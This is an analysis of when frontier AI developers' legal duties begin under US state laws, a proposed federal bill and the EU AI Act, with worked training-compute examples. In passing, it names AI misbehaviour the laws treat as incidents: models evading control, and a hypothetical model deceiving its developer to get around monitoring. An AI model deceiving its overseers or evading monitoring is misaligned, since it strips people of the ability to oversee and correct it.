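# When AI Developers' Legal Duties Begin: Registration, Licensing and Automatic Obligations

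## How a legal duty comes to apply to an AI developer

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now place duties on the companies that build the most capable models. A company may have to publish a safety plan or report accidents to a state agency. Each law must specify what triggers its duties. They can begin when a company takes an official step, such as signing a register or obtaining a licence, or they can apply automatically to every company that fits a written definition, even if no official knows about it. The choice affects what a regulator can check and what a company could gain by not identifying itself.

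*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal proposals in the United States as of early December 2026. These laws and proposals share much of their vocabulary but differ on how a developer becomes subject to them.

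### The parts of a duty

A regulatory duty has five parts: who it covers, what event triggers it, what conduct it requires, how someone would discover a breach, and what the penalty is. All five are easy to find in the California Legislature's frontier AI law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties. Both numbers are thresholds that determine whom the law covers. A trigger is the fact or act that makes a duty begin to apply. Starting a large enough training run brings a person under SB 53, and particular duties have their own triggers. Releasing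 a model triggers a duty to publish a report about it. Discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, starts a 15-day deadline for telling California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

To detect breaches, the law relies on what developers publish and report, on incident reports from the public, and on employees, whom it protects when they disclose violations. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it.

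A legal duty and the penalty for breaching it can apply to different developers or start at different times. The penalty clause in SB 53 covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must still file release reports and incident reports but doesn't face that penalty if it fails to. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine began a year later. The European Commission (2025) pointed out in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that the duties still applied in the meantime.

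A separate dispute concerns how the law should determine which developers it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that coverage should depend on the company, for example on its annual spending on AI research, because the operations used to train any one model are getting harder to count and less indicative of what the model can do. A legislature that accepted this argument would still have to choose between duties that apply immediately and duties that begin only after a filing.

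### Four designs

An automatic duty applies to everyone who meets a legal definition, without any filing or official decision. A speed limit works this way, and so do the main duties in SB 53. The developer has to work out for itself whether the law covers it, which is a burden when coverage depends on a technical quantity. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether a person can know before training starts that the law will apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

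New York keeps the automatic duties and adds a duty to register, meaning to enter one's name or model on an official list. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines frontier developers in the same words as California. It forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day the filing is missing. The developer has to file the statement and pay its share of the agency's costs, but unlike a licence applicant, it does not need the agency's approval. A developer that never files still owes the safety framework and the incident reports, because those duties depend only on whether it meets the definition.

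Under a registration-dependent duty, only developers that have registered must produce the safety plan or the incident reports. A developer that does not register has at most broken the rule requiring registration, and if registration is voluntary, it has broken no rule. California, New York and the EU do not structure their main frontier duties this way, although one provision of California's SB 53 does so on a small scale. The state may designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to its own, and a developer that declares its intent to follow the federal standard then becomes liable under California law for failing to meet it. A developer that makes no declaration remains subject to California's own reporting rule.

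A licence is official permission that a developer needs before it can lawfully carry out an activity, and the authority can refuse to grant it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of advanced models.

Notification is distinct from registration, licensing and automatic obligations. It means telling an authority that a model or company has met some condition, without waiting for approval. The EU requires notification within two weeks, alongside duties that otherwise apply automatically.

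The four designs overlap more than their names suggest. A ban on releasing a model without a licence is itself an automatic duty, since it binds people who have never applied for one. A compulsory duty to register is also automatic. In a registration-dependent scheme, however, the safety rules apply only after registration, so a developer that avoids registering breaches only the duty to register.

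### The moment a duty begins

Lawyers use "ex ante" for regulation that applies before harm occurs or before a product reaches the market. Such regulation does not have to involve a register or a permit, because when a duty begins and what kind of trigger it has are separate choices.

The case for regulating AI before release predates the current laws. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that misuse is hard to prevent after release, and that models spread quickly. They concluded that regulation has to cover development as well as release. These arguments concern when regulation should apply. They treated registration and reporting as ways to give regulators visibility, and discussed licensing separately as one possible way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority with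 the power to punish.

European law imposes an automatic duty that applies well before release. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models) must assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life cycle. The European Commission interprets the life cycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The provider's obligations apply even if no one has yet put the model on a list.

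*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) calls for national registers of frontier models without licensing. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it, which may be months after training began. Duties would therefore start later than under the other scheme, which has no registration step. Licensing is a partial exception because developers need permission before the licensed activity begins, but a legislature must still decide whether that activity is training or release.

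### Training compute

The frontier laws mostly measure models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A developer can estimate the figure from two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of training tokens, the words and fragments of words from which the model learns. For some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission gives this approximation:

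C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens gives an estimated 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and 20% above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

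A second formula in the Commission's guidelines can be used to work out when the model crosses each line. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Suppose the developer uses 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with the peak speed (989 trillion operations per second) and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples. The chips then perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations a day. The model passes the EU line on the fifth day and the American line on the 47th, and the run ends on the 57th.

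These dates are approximate. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and for 1.2 × 10^26 that margin runs from 8.4 × 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^26. The developer is far above the EU threshold anywhere in that range, but whether it is above the American threshold depends on how accurate its estimate is. Later fine-tuning would raise the total, since it also counts under the California and New York definitions.

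### One developer under the four designs

Suppose this developer has revenue above $500 million and operates in both California and New York. To make the four designs comparable, assume they all use the 10^26 threshold and impose the same three substantive duties: publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents, and publishing a report on each model at release. The automatic duty then resembles California's law, and the automatic duty with registration resembles New York's. The other two designs are hypothetical. One makes the duties depend on registration, which is required before release, and the other requires a licence for release only.

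| Design | Training starts (day 1) | Model crosses 10^26 (day 47) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic duty | Developer owes the framework and incident reports. Authority knows what the developer has published or reported. | No new duty and no new information. | Developer owes the release report. Authority may learn of the model only when the public does. |
| Automatic duty plus registration duty | Developer owes the same, plus a filing. Authority has its name, main owners and a contact person. | No new duty. Authority has the name but no notice of the crossing. | Developer owes the release report. Authority knows whom to ask if none appears. |
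| Registration-dependent duty | Developer owes nothing. Authority has no filing. | Unchanged. | Once registered, developer owes all three duties and authority knows of it and its model. If unregistered, it owes only the missing registration. |
| Licence | Developer owes nothing yet. Authority has no application. | Unchanged, unless the developer applies early. | Developer may not release without approval. Authority knows what the application contains. |

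The middle column is almost empty. For the two automatic designs, this is because the American definitions cover a person who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Coverage therefore begins on the first day of training, and crossing the threshold later changes nothing. However, the same statutes define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a lawyer might question whether a model still in training qualifies.

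A developer may also come under the law partway through training. If it plans to train on 15 trillion tokens, it expects to use 9 × 10^25 operations, and the law does not cover it at the start. If it decides halfway through to continue to 20 trillion, the law arguably applies from the day of that decision. The developer's own files may contain the only record of that date.

For a developer that obeys the law, the two automatic designs differ fairly little. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the agency may have heard from such a company well before a release. The difference matters more when a developer ignores the law. New York's agency can at least compare its list with the companies it reads about, and it can penalise a missing filing without having to prove anything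 about the company's safety work.

### The argument on each side

The argument for a register is that an authority would know whom to watch. McKernon and colleagues write that it would let a government identify the models to which a rule applies. They add that in ordinary corporate registration a company names an agent to accept legal papers, which is how a lawsuit or an enforcement action starts. A register may add little today, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, few enough to identify from news reports. It would become more useful if cheaper computing brought many more firms over a fixed threshold.

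The argument for automatic duties is that they follow from what a company has done, so it gains no exemption by staying off a list. A regulator that finds the company late can still pursue it for the safety duties it neglected in the meantime. However the duties are defined, though, a company may still avoid the cost of complying if it stays undiscovered. Companies would also still be tempted to game the measurement of compute to keep a model just under the threshold, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan point to.

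## United States: automatic duties, with and without a required filing

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover almost exactly the same developers, because they share the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Long passages of the two laws are identical. But New York, unlike California, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, so comparing the laws shows fairly clearly what a compulsory filing adds to automatic duties.

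Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows California's law closely but adds the disclosure statement. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

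### Duties that apply by definition

In both states, a frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

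Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover the same ten subjects in each state, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Neither law sets a standard for the framework to meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators before the final vote, explains that the bill requires developers only to describe whether and how they manage these risks. New York's wording is slightly stricter. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while a developer in California must describe how it "approaches" them.

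The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours, and according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, that period starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on a Monday that a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In New York the report is due on Thursday. In California the developer might argue that it "discovered" the incident only when an internal investigation confirmed it two weeks later, which would make the report due almost a month after the engineers found the evidence. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority,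 such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers in California and New York also send the state government summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while a New York developer needs the state's agreement.

None of these duties depends on the disclosure statement, so a developer cannot postpone them in New York by failing to file it. A company below the thresholds does not come under the Act by filing.

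### New York's disclosure statement

New York's filing rules are in section 1428 of its General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). Large frontier developers may not build, release or run a frontier model even partly in the state unless they have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the state's costs. A developer that trains its models in another state but operates them in New York must also file.

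The developer files with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners; and
- a main contact person and two substitutes, with the main contact responsible for answering official inquiries.

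A privately held developer, or one whose ultimate parent is privately held, must list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and many have none.

The statute's list does not include models, training compute figures or safety information. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which appears to let the office ask for more.

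A statement is valid for two years at most. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or if the information in the statement materially changes. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed but must keep their contact details private.

Section 1428 has no grace period for a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer. If a frontier developer's annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, because the definition is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year. From that day, it may not operate its model in New York without a statement on file. In practice, it would have to prepare the filing before the end of 2027.

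The cost shares pay for administering the whole Act, including the review of incident reports. The New York State Legislature provided for "pro rata" shares but did not specify whether the office should divide the cost equally or by revenue. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers split that equally, each would owe $500,000. Large frontier developers must pay their share whether or not they have filed.

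A developer must file a statement to operate, but section 1428 does not provide for any decision by the office. The office does not review the developer's safety work before accepting a statement, and the section gives it no power to refuse or withdraw one because it considers a model dangerous. It could presumably treat a statement with missing information as not filed.

### What a New York developer risks by not filing

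A developer that operates without a current statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day and must also pay any share of costs it owes. The office can impose the penalty itself after giving notice and holding a hearing. A developer that submits false information and fails to correct it faces the same daily penalty.

The penalty applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the phrase to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company contesting a fine could argue that the term is undefined.

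Much larger penalties are available for other breaches. Under section 1427, which the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) reproduces, the state's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The section covers four kinds of breach:

- failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires;
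- making a false statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- failing to report an incident; and
- failing to follow the framework.

It does not mention the disclosure statement by name, so whether these penalties also cover non-filing is open to argument.

The Attorney General would have a reasonable case. A disclosure statement is a document the Act requires, and in ordinary English a company that files a document with an agency transmits it. Section 1428 also imposes its daily penalty "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act, which suggests that the legislature expected it to overlap with other penalties.

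The developer's case seems somewhat stronger. The legislature used "transmit" for the quarterly risk summaries and "file" for the disclosure statement, although it also used "filing" for an incident report. It gave non-filing its own penalty and enforcer. The wording of section 1427 also comes almost verbatim from the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which could not have been written to cover a disclosure statement because that bill doesn't require one. A simpler explanation for "in addition to" is that a company that never files may also have failed to publish a framework, and the phrase makes clear that paying the daily penalty does not settle that breach.

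The law is not yet in force, so no court has decided the question. Until one does, a developer can be sure only that it would owe the $1,000 a day and the unpaid costs.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, which summarizes the bill as the legislature passed it, gives the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as New York's law.

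The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit, for which large developers must hire an independent third party to check whether they are complying with the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require this. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois also strengthened companies' internal channels for employees to report problems, and barred its cities and counties from regulating AI themselves.

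An audit gives the state much better information about a developer's safety work than a list of names and addresses would. But the developer hires the auditor, so a company that wrongly believes it is below the law's threshold, or pretends to be, will not commission an audit.

It is less clear whether Illinois also followed New York in requiring a disclosure statement. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls the three state laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audits. But California and New York already differ on whether developers must file a statement, so that description would fit an Illinois law with or without the requirement.

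### A national version

A bill now before Congress would create a nationwide filing like New York's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the stand-alone bill is drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

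The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose automatic duties much like those in state laws. Frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and submit summaries of risks from internal use. The bill defines incidents more broadly than the California and New York laws do. A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, as would the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

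Section 4(k) copies much of New York's section 1428, including the ownership rules and the three contacts. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the statements and publish a list of the developers that filed them.

| | New York, section 1428 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
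| First filing due | As soon as the developer qualifies, from 1 January 2027 | One year after enactment or 90 days after the developer qualifies, whichever is later |
| Routine renewal | Every two years | Every year |
| Payment | A share of the cost of running the whole Act | A fee to cover the cost of the filing system |
| Penalty for not filing | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Who enforces it | The state office, after a hearing | The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, by suing |

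The FRONTIER Act may also start its duties later in a training run than California and New York do. Those states cover a developer that has started training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The bill leaves those words out. It covers an entity that has trained, or started training, a frontier model "using" that much computing power, and a court could take this to mean that the developer must already have used it. Under that reading, in the earlier example of a 57-day training run that crosses 10^26 operations on day 47, a developer new to the frontier would qualify that day and have until day 137 to file. It could finish and release the model well before then.

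A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day. The general penalty for breaching section 4 is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The filing rule is part of section 4, so on a plain reading the larger penalty also covers failure to file. A developer that operated for 100 days without filing a statement would owe $1 million under the specific rule and up to $100 million under the general one.

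A court might still apply only the specific $10,000 penalty, because that penalty would add little if the general one already applied. The federal bill's larger penalty does seem to cover non-filing, but the bill lacks New York's phrase allowing penalties "in addition to" any others, so it does not state that a developer could owe both. New York's larger penalty, however, does not clearly cover non-filing.

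An injunction could matter more to a developer than either sum. The general enforcement clause lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance with section 4. Since that section forbids operating a frontier model without a current statement, a court could in principle order a developer to file one or stop operating the model. New York's Act does not mention injunctions.

As in New York, the official who received the statement would not approve anything. The bill would instead license the organisations that check developers. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The government could halt a model only through a separate procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary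 of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground. Breaking such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, a thousand times the rate for a missing disclosure statement.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026 as the latest action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

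If the bill did pass, it would probably displace New York's filing requirement. Trahan's office says the clause limiting state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could no longer impose their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the federal duties.

### Arguments for and against the filing

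Supporters of these laws have mostly defended disclosure in general. New York's legislature found that developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some provided too little information or were inconsistent. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes him praising the bill for focusing on the largest developers and giving them clear rules. These arguments support requiring safety reports at least as well as requiring a filing of names and addresses.

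The filing's contents can provide more specific reasons to require it. The office has a named person to call when an incident report is late or unclear. The ownership list could help it work out which companies are affiliates, and therefore whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The cost shares give the office a source of money, whereas SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to collect and review reports without charging developers for the work.

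California's reasons for not requiring a filing are harder to identify. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a "very light-touch approach" that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. In response to opponents of SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee does not list a register among the provisions they gave up. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it.

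California may lose little by not requiring a filing, because there are so few frontier developers. A large developer that obeys SB 53 publishes its framework on its website, where any official can find it, and a developer willing to ignore the safety duties may also ignore a filing duty. A filing requirement could be more useful for a company that is new to the frontier and unsure whether the law covers it. Such a company might overlook a general duty to publish a framework but notice that it must file paperwork before it can operate.

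Another objection is that filing separately in each state would duplicate work and add to the emerging patchwork of state AI laws that Levi and colleagues warn about. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily complete one short form, but dealing with twenty states' forms, renewal dates and cost shares would be more of a nuisance, which helps explain the appeal of a single national filing.

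In New York, the office can also require more information in the disclosure statement, and section 1429 lets it consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. If it required each model's name and training compute, the state would have a register of frontier models as well as of the companies that build them.

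## The European Union: automatic classification backed by notification

The European Union requires notice about individual models, whereas New York's disclosure statement covers the company. Under the AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when a model has used or will use more than 10^25 operations in training. The safety duties apply because the model meets a legal definition, so a developer that fails to notify the Commission still owes them, at least as the Commission reads the Act.

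The Act also sets up a database for AI products in sensitive fields such as recruitment. The EU's institutions disagreed over whether a company that claims an exemption should still have to register its product there.

### Classification under Article 51

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. The Commission's rough test for the lower tier is whether a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source releases are exempt from the documentation rules.

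Article 51 places a model in the upper tier, as one with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can't easily apply that test to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

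The capability test changes as the technology improves. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may no longer be. The compute threshold, by contrast, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

In practice, classification depends mostly on the compute threshold. The European Commission says in its answers to developers' questions that it does not expect providers to notify it or comply with the safety duties for a model below 10^25, unless it has designated that model itself. This is narrower than Article 51. A model that matched the leading ones with compute below the threshold would seem to qualify automatically under the article, but its provider could reasonably wait to hear from the Commission.

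Article 55 gives the provider of an upper-tier model four further duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

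### Two weeks to notify

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two-week period can therefore start before the model meets the condition.

The example developer's run passes 10^25 on its fifth day, about 8% of the way through, but the two weeks for giving notice start as soon as the developer's estimate shows that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate training compute before they start. If this developer finishes its estimate 30 days before training, its notice is due 16 days before training. If it finishes the day before training, the notice is due on day 14, a quarter of the way through the run. If the two weeks started only when the run passed the threshold, the notice would be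 due on day 19, by which time the run would have used about four times the threshold.

It is less clear when a developer planning to use 9 × 10^24 operations must notify the Commission. The Commission allows a 30% margin in estimates, so the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep tracking its compute and notify once it knows the model will cross, but a notice may be due as soon as crossing is "reasonably likely". A cautious company would probably notify at the start, since doing so takes little effort.

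The notice can be short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures (1.2 × 10^26 for the example developer) and describe how the provider calculated it. New York's office would know the company's owners and contacts but not its compute estimate.

The penalties differ even more. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to notify. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the safety duties. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, whereas a year without a statement in New York would cost it $365,000.

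### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which would count against the example developer. A provider whose model is only slightly above 10^25 has a better case, because the most advanced models now use far more compute.

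Safety measures don't help a provider avoid classification. The Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and it counts the safeguards only towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a 57-day training run could finish before the Commission responds. The provider's duties continue while it waits, so it cannot delay them by submitting a weak argument. They end on the day the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties will have applied since the model met the condition. If the facts behind an acceptance later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

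### Designation, and whether duties depend on the notice

The Commission can designate a model that has met the condition but whose provider never notified anyone. It can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. These criteria include the number of users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules. A provider whose model is designated in this second way can ask for a reassessment after six months.

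The start of the duties depends on which situation applies:

| What happens | When the systemic-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| Model passes 10^25 and the provider notifies | When the model meets the condition |
| Provider notifies and contests, and the Commission rejects its argument | When the model meets the condition |
| Provider notifies and contests, and the Commission accepts its argument | When the model meets the condition, ending when the provider learns of the decision |
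| Provider stays silent and the Commission later designates the model | When the model meets the condition |
| Commission designates a model on the annex criteria | When the provider learns of the decision |

The first four rows describe automatic duties, while in the last row the official decision creates the duty. None of these duties depends on the provider's own notice.

The structure of the Act suggests that a provider's duties begin on the day its model qualifies for the upper tier, even if the provider never notifies the Commission. Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities without mentioning a notice, and Article 55 applies to providers of models in that class. The European Commission reads the articles this way in paragraphs 27 and 46 of its guidelines. A lawyer could still argue that a silent provider's duties begin only at designation, because Article 52 lets the Commission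 designate a model that nobody notified, and designation would seem unnecessary if the model already belonged to the upper tier. But that reading would reward hiding, since a developer that kept quiet would owe nothing until the Commission found it. If the duties begin earlier, designation still serves to put the model's status on record.

This reading seems clearly better, but it is not final. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

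To designate a model from a provider that has not notified it, the Commission has to learn that the model exists. The Act's scientific panel, to which the Commission has appointed 60 independent experts, can send it a formal alert about a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, was adding 38 staff, and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers in the industry. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its provider. These channels should work fairly well for a model that people outside the company use, but they are weaker for one that only its developer has seen.

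### The list of models

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one. Its official web page for the rule, *Article 52*, links to the guidelines but not to a list. In its published answers to developers, the Commission explains how designation works but does not name any model it has designated. It may still have designated one without publicising it.

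Providers' duties apply even without a list, so its absence mainly affects outsiders. A company that buys access to a model cannot look up whether the provider owes the Article 55 duties, and a researcher who suspects that a developer failed to notify has no list to check.

### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's definitions depend more on whether a model reaches the market than the American ones do. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate clause exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

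A developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff can therefore argue that the rules for providers do not apply. The European Commission accepts this argument only in part, because its guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission later wrote that internal use counts "at least" in those cases, so other internal uses could also count.

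Suppose the example developer never sells its new model. If it uses the model to screen job applicants in Paris, the model is covered because that use affects people's rights. If the model generates training data for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, the developer would have some difficulty denying that this use is essential to the product. If a team in California uses the model only to test ideas for future models, the developer has a strong case that it has placed nothing on the EU market.

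It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in training. The main argument for covering them is that several rules would make little sense otherwise. Article 52 calls for notice before training ends, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the preamble refers to a model's entire life cycle. But a model in development may fall outside the Act's definition altogether. The Commission seems to think coverage depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. Its guidelines ask for notice from developers training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market.

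The developer's intention therefore matters, as it does in California. A company that trains a model with no plan to release it might not have to notify the Commission. If the company decided six months later to release the model, the Commission would receive the notice long after the training, which it had hoped to learn about in advance.

The Commission has another argument for covering some unreleased models. It treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. On this reading, if a provider has released one version in the EU, a newer version it is still testing is part of a model already on the market. The provider would then find it hard to invoke the exclusion for research before market release.

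The same reading can also help developers. Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that a version released today may still qualify for this grace period if its pre-training run is old enough. A developer could therefore delay its duties by building on an old model instead of training a new one, although few leading developers would want to do so for that reason alone.

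### The first information requests

The dispute over unreleased models now has practical consequences. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Under an automatic duty, companies should check for themselves whether they meet the criteria, and Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, concluded that the office expects them to have done so.

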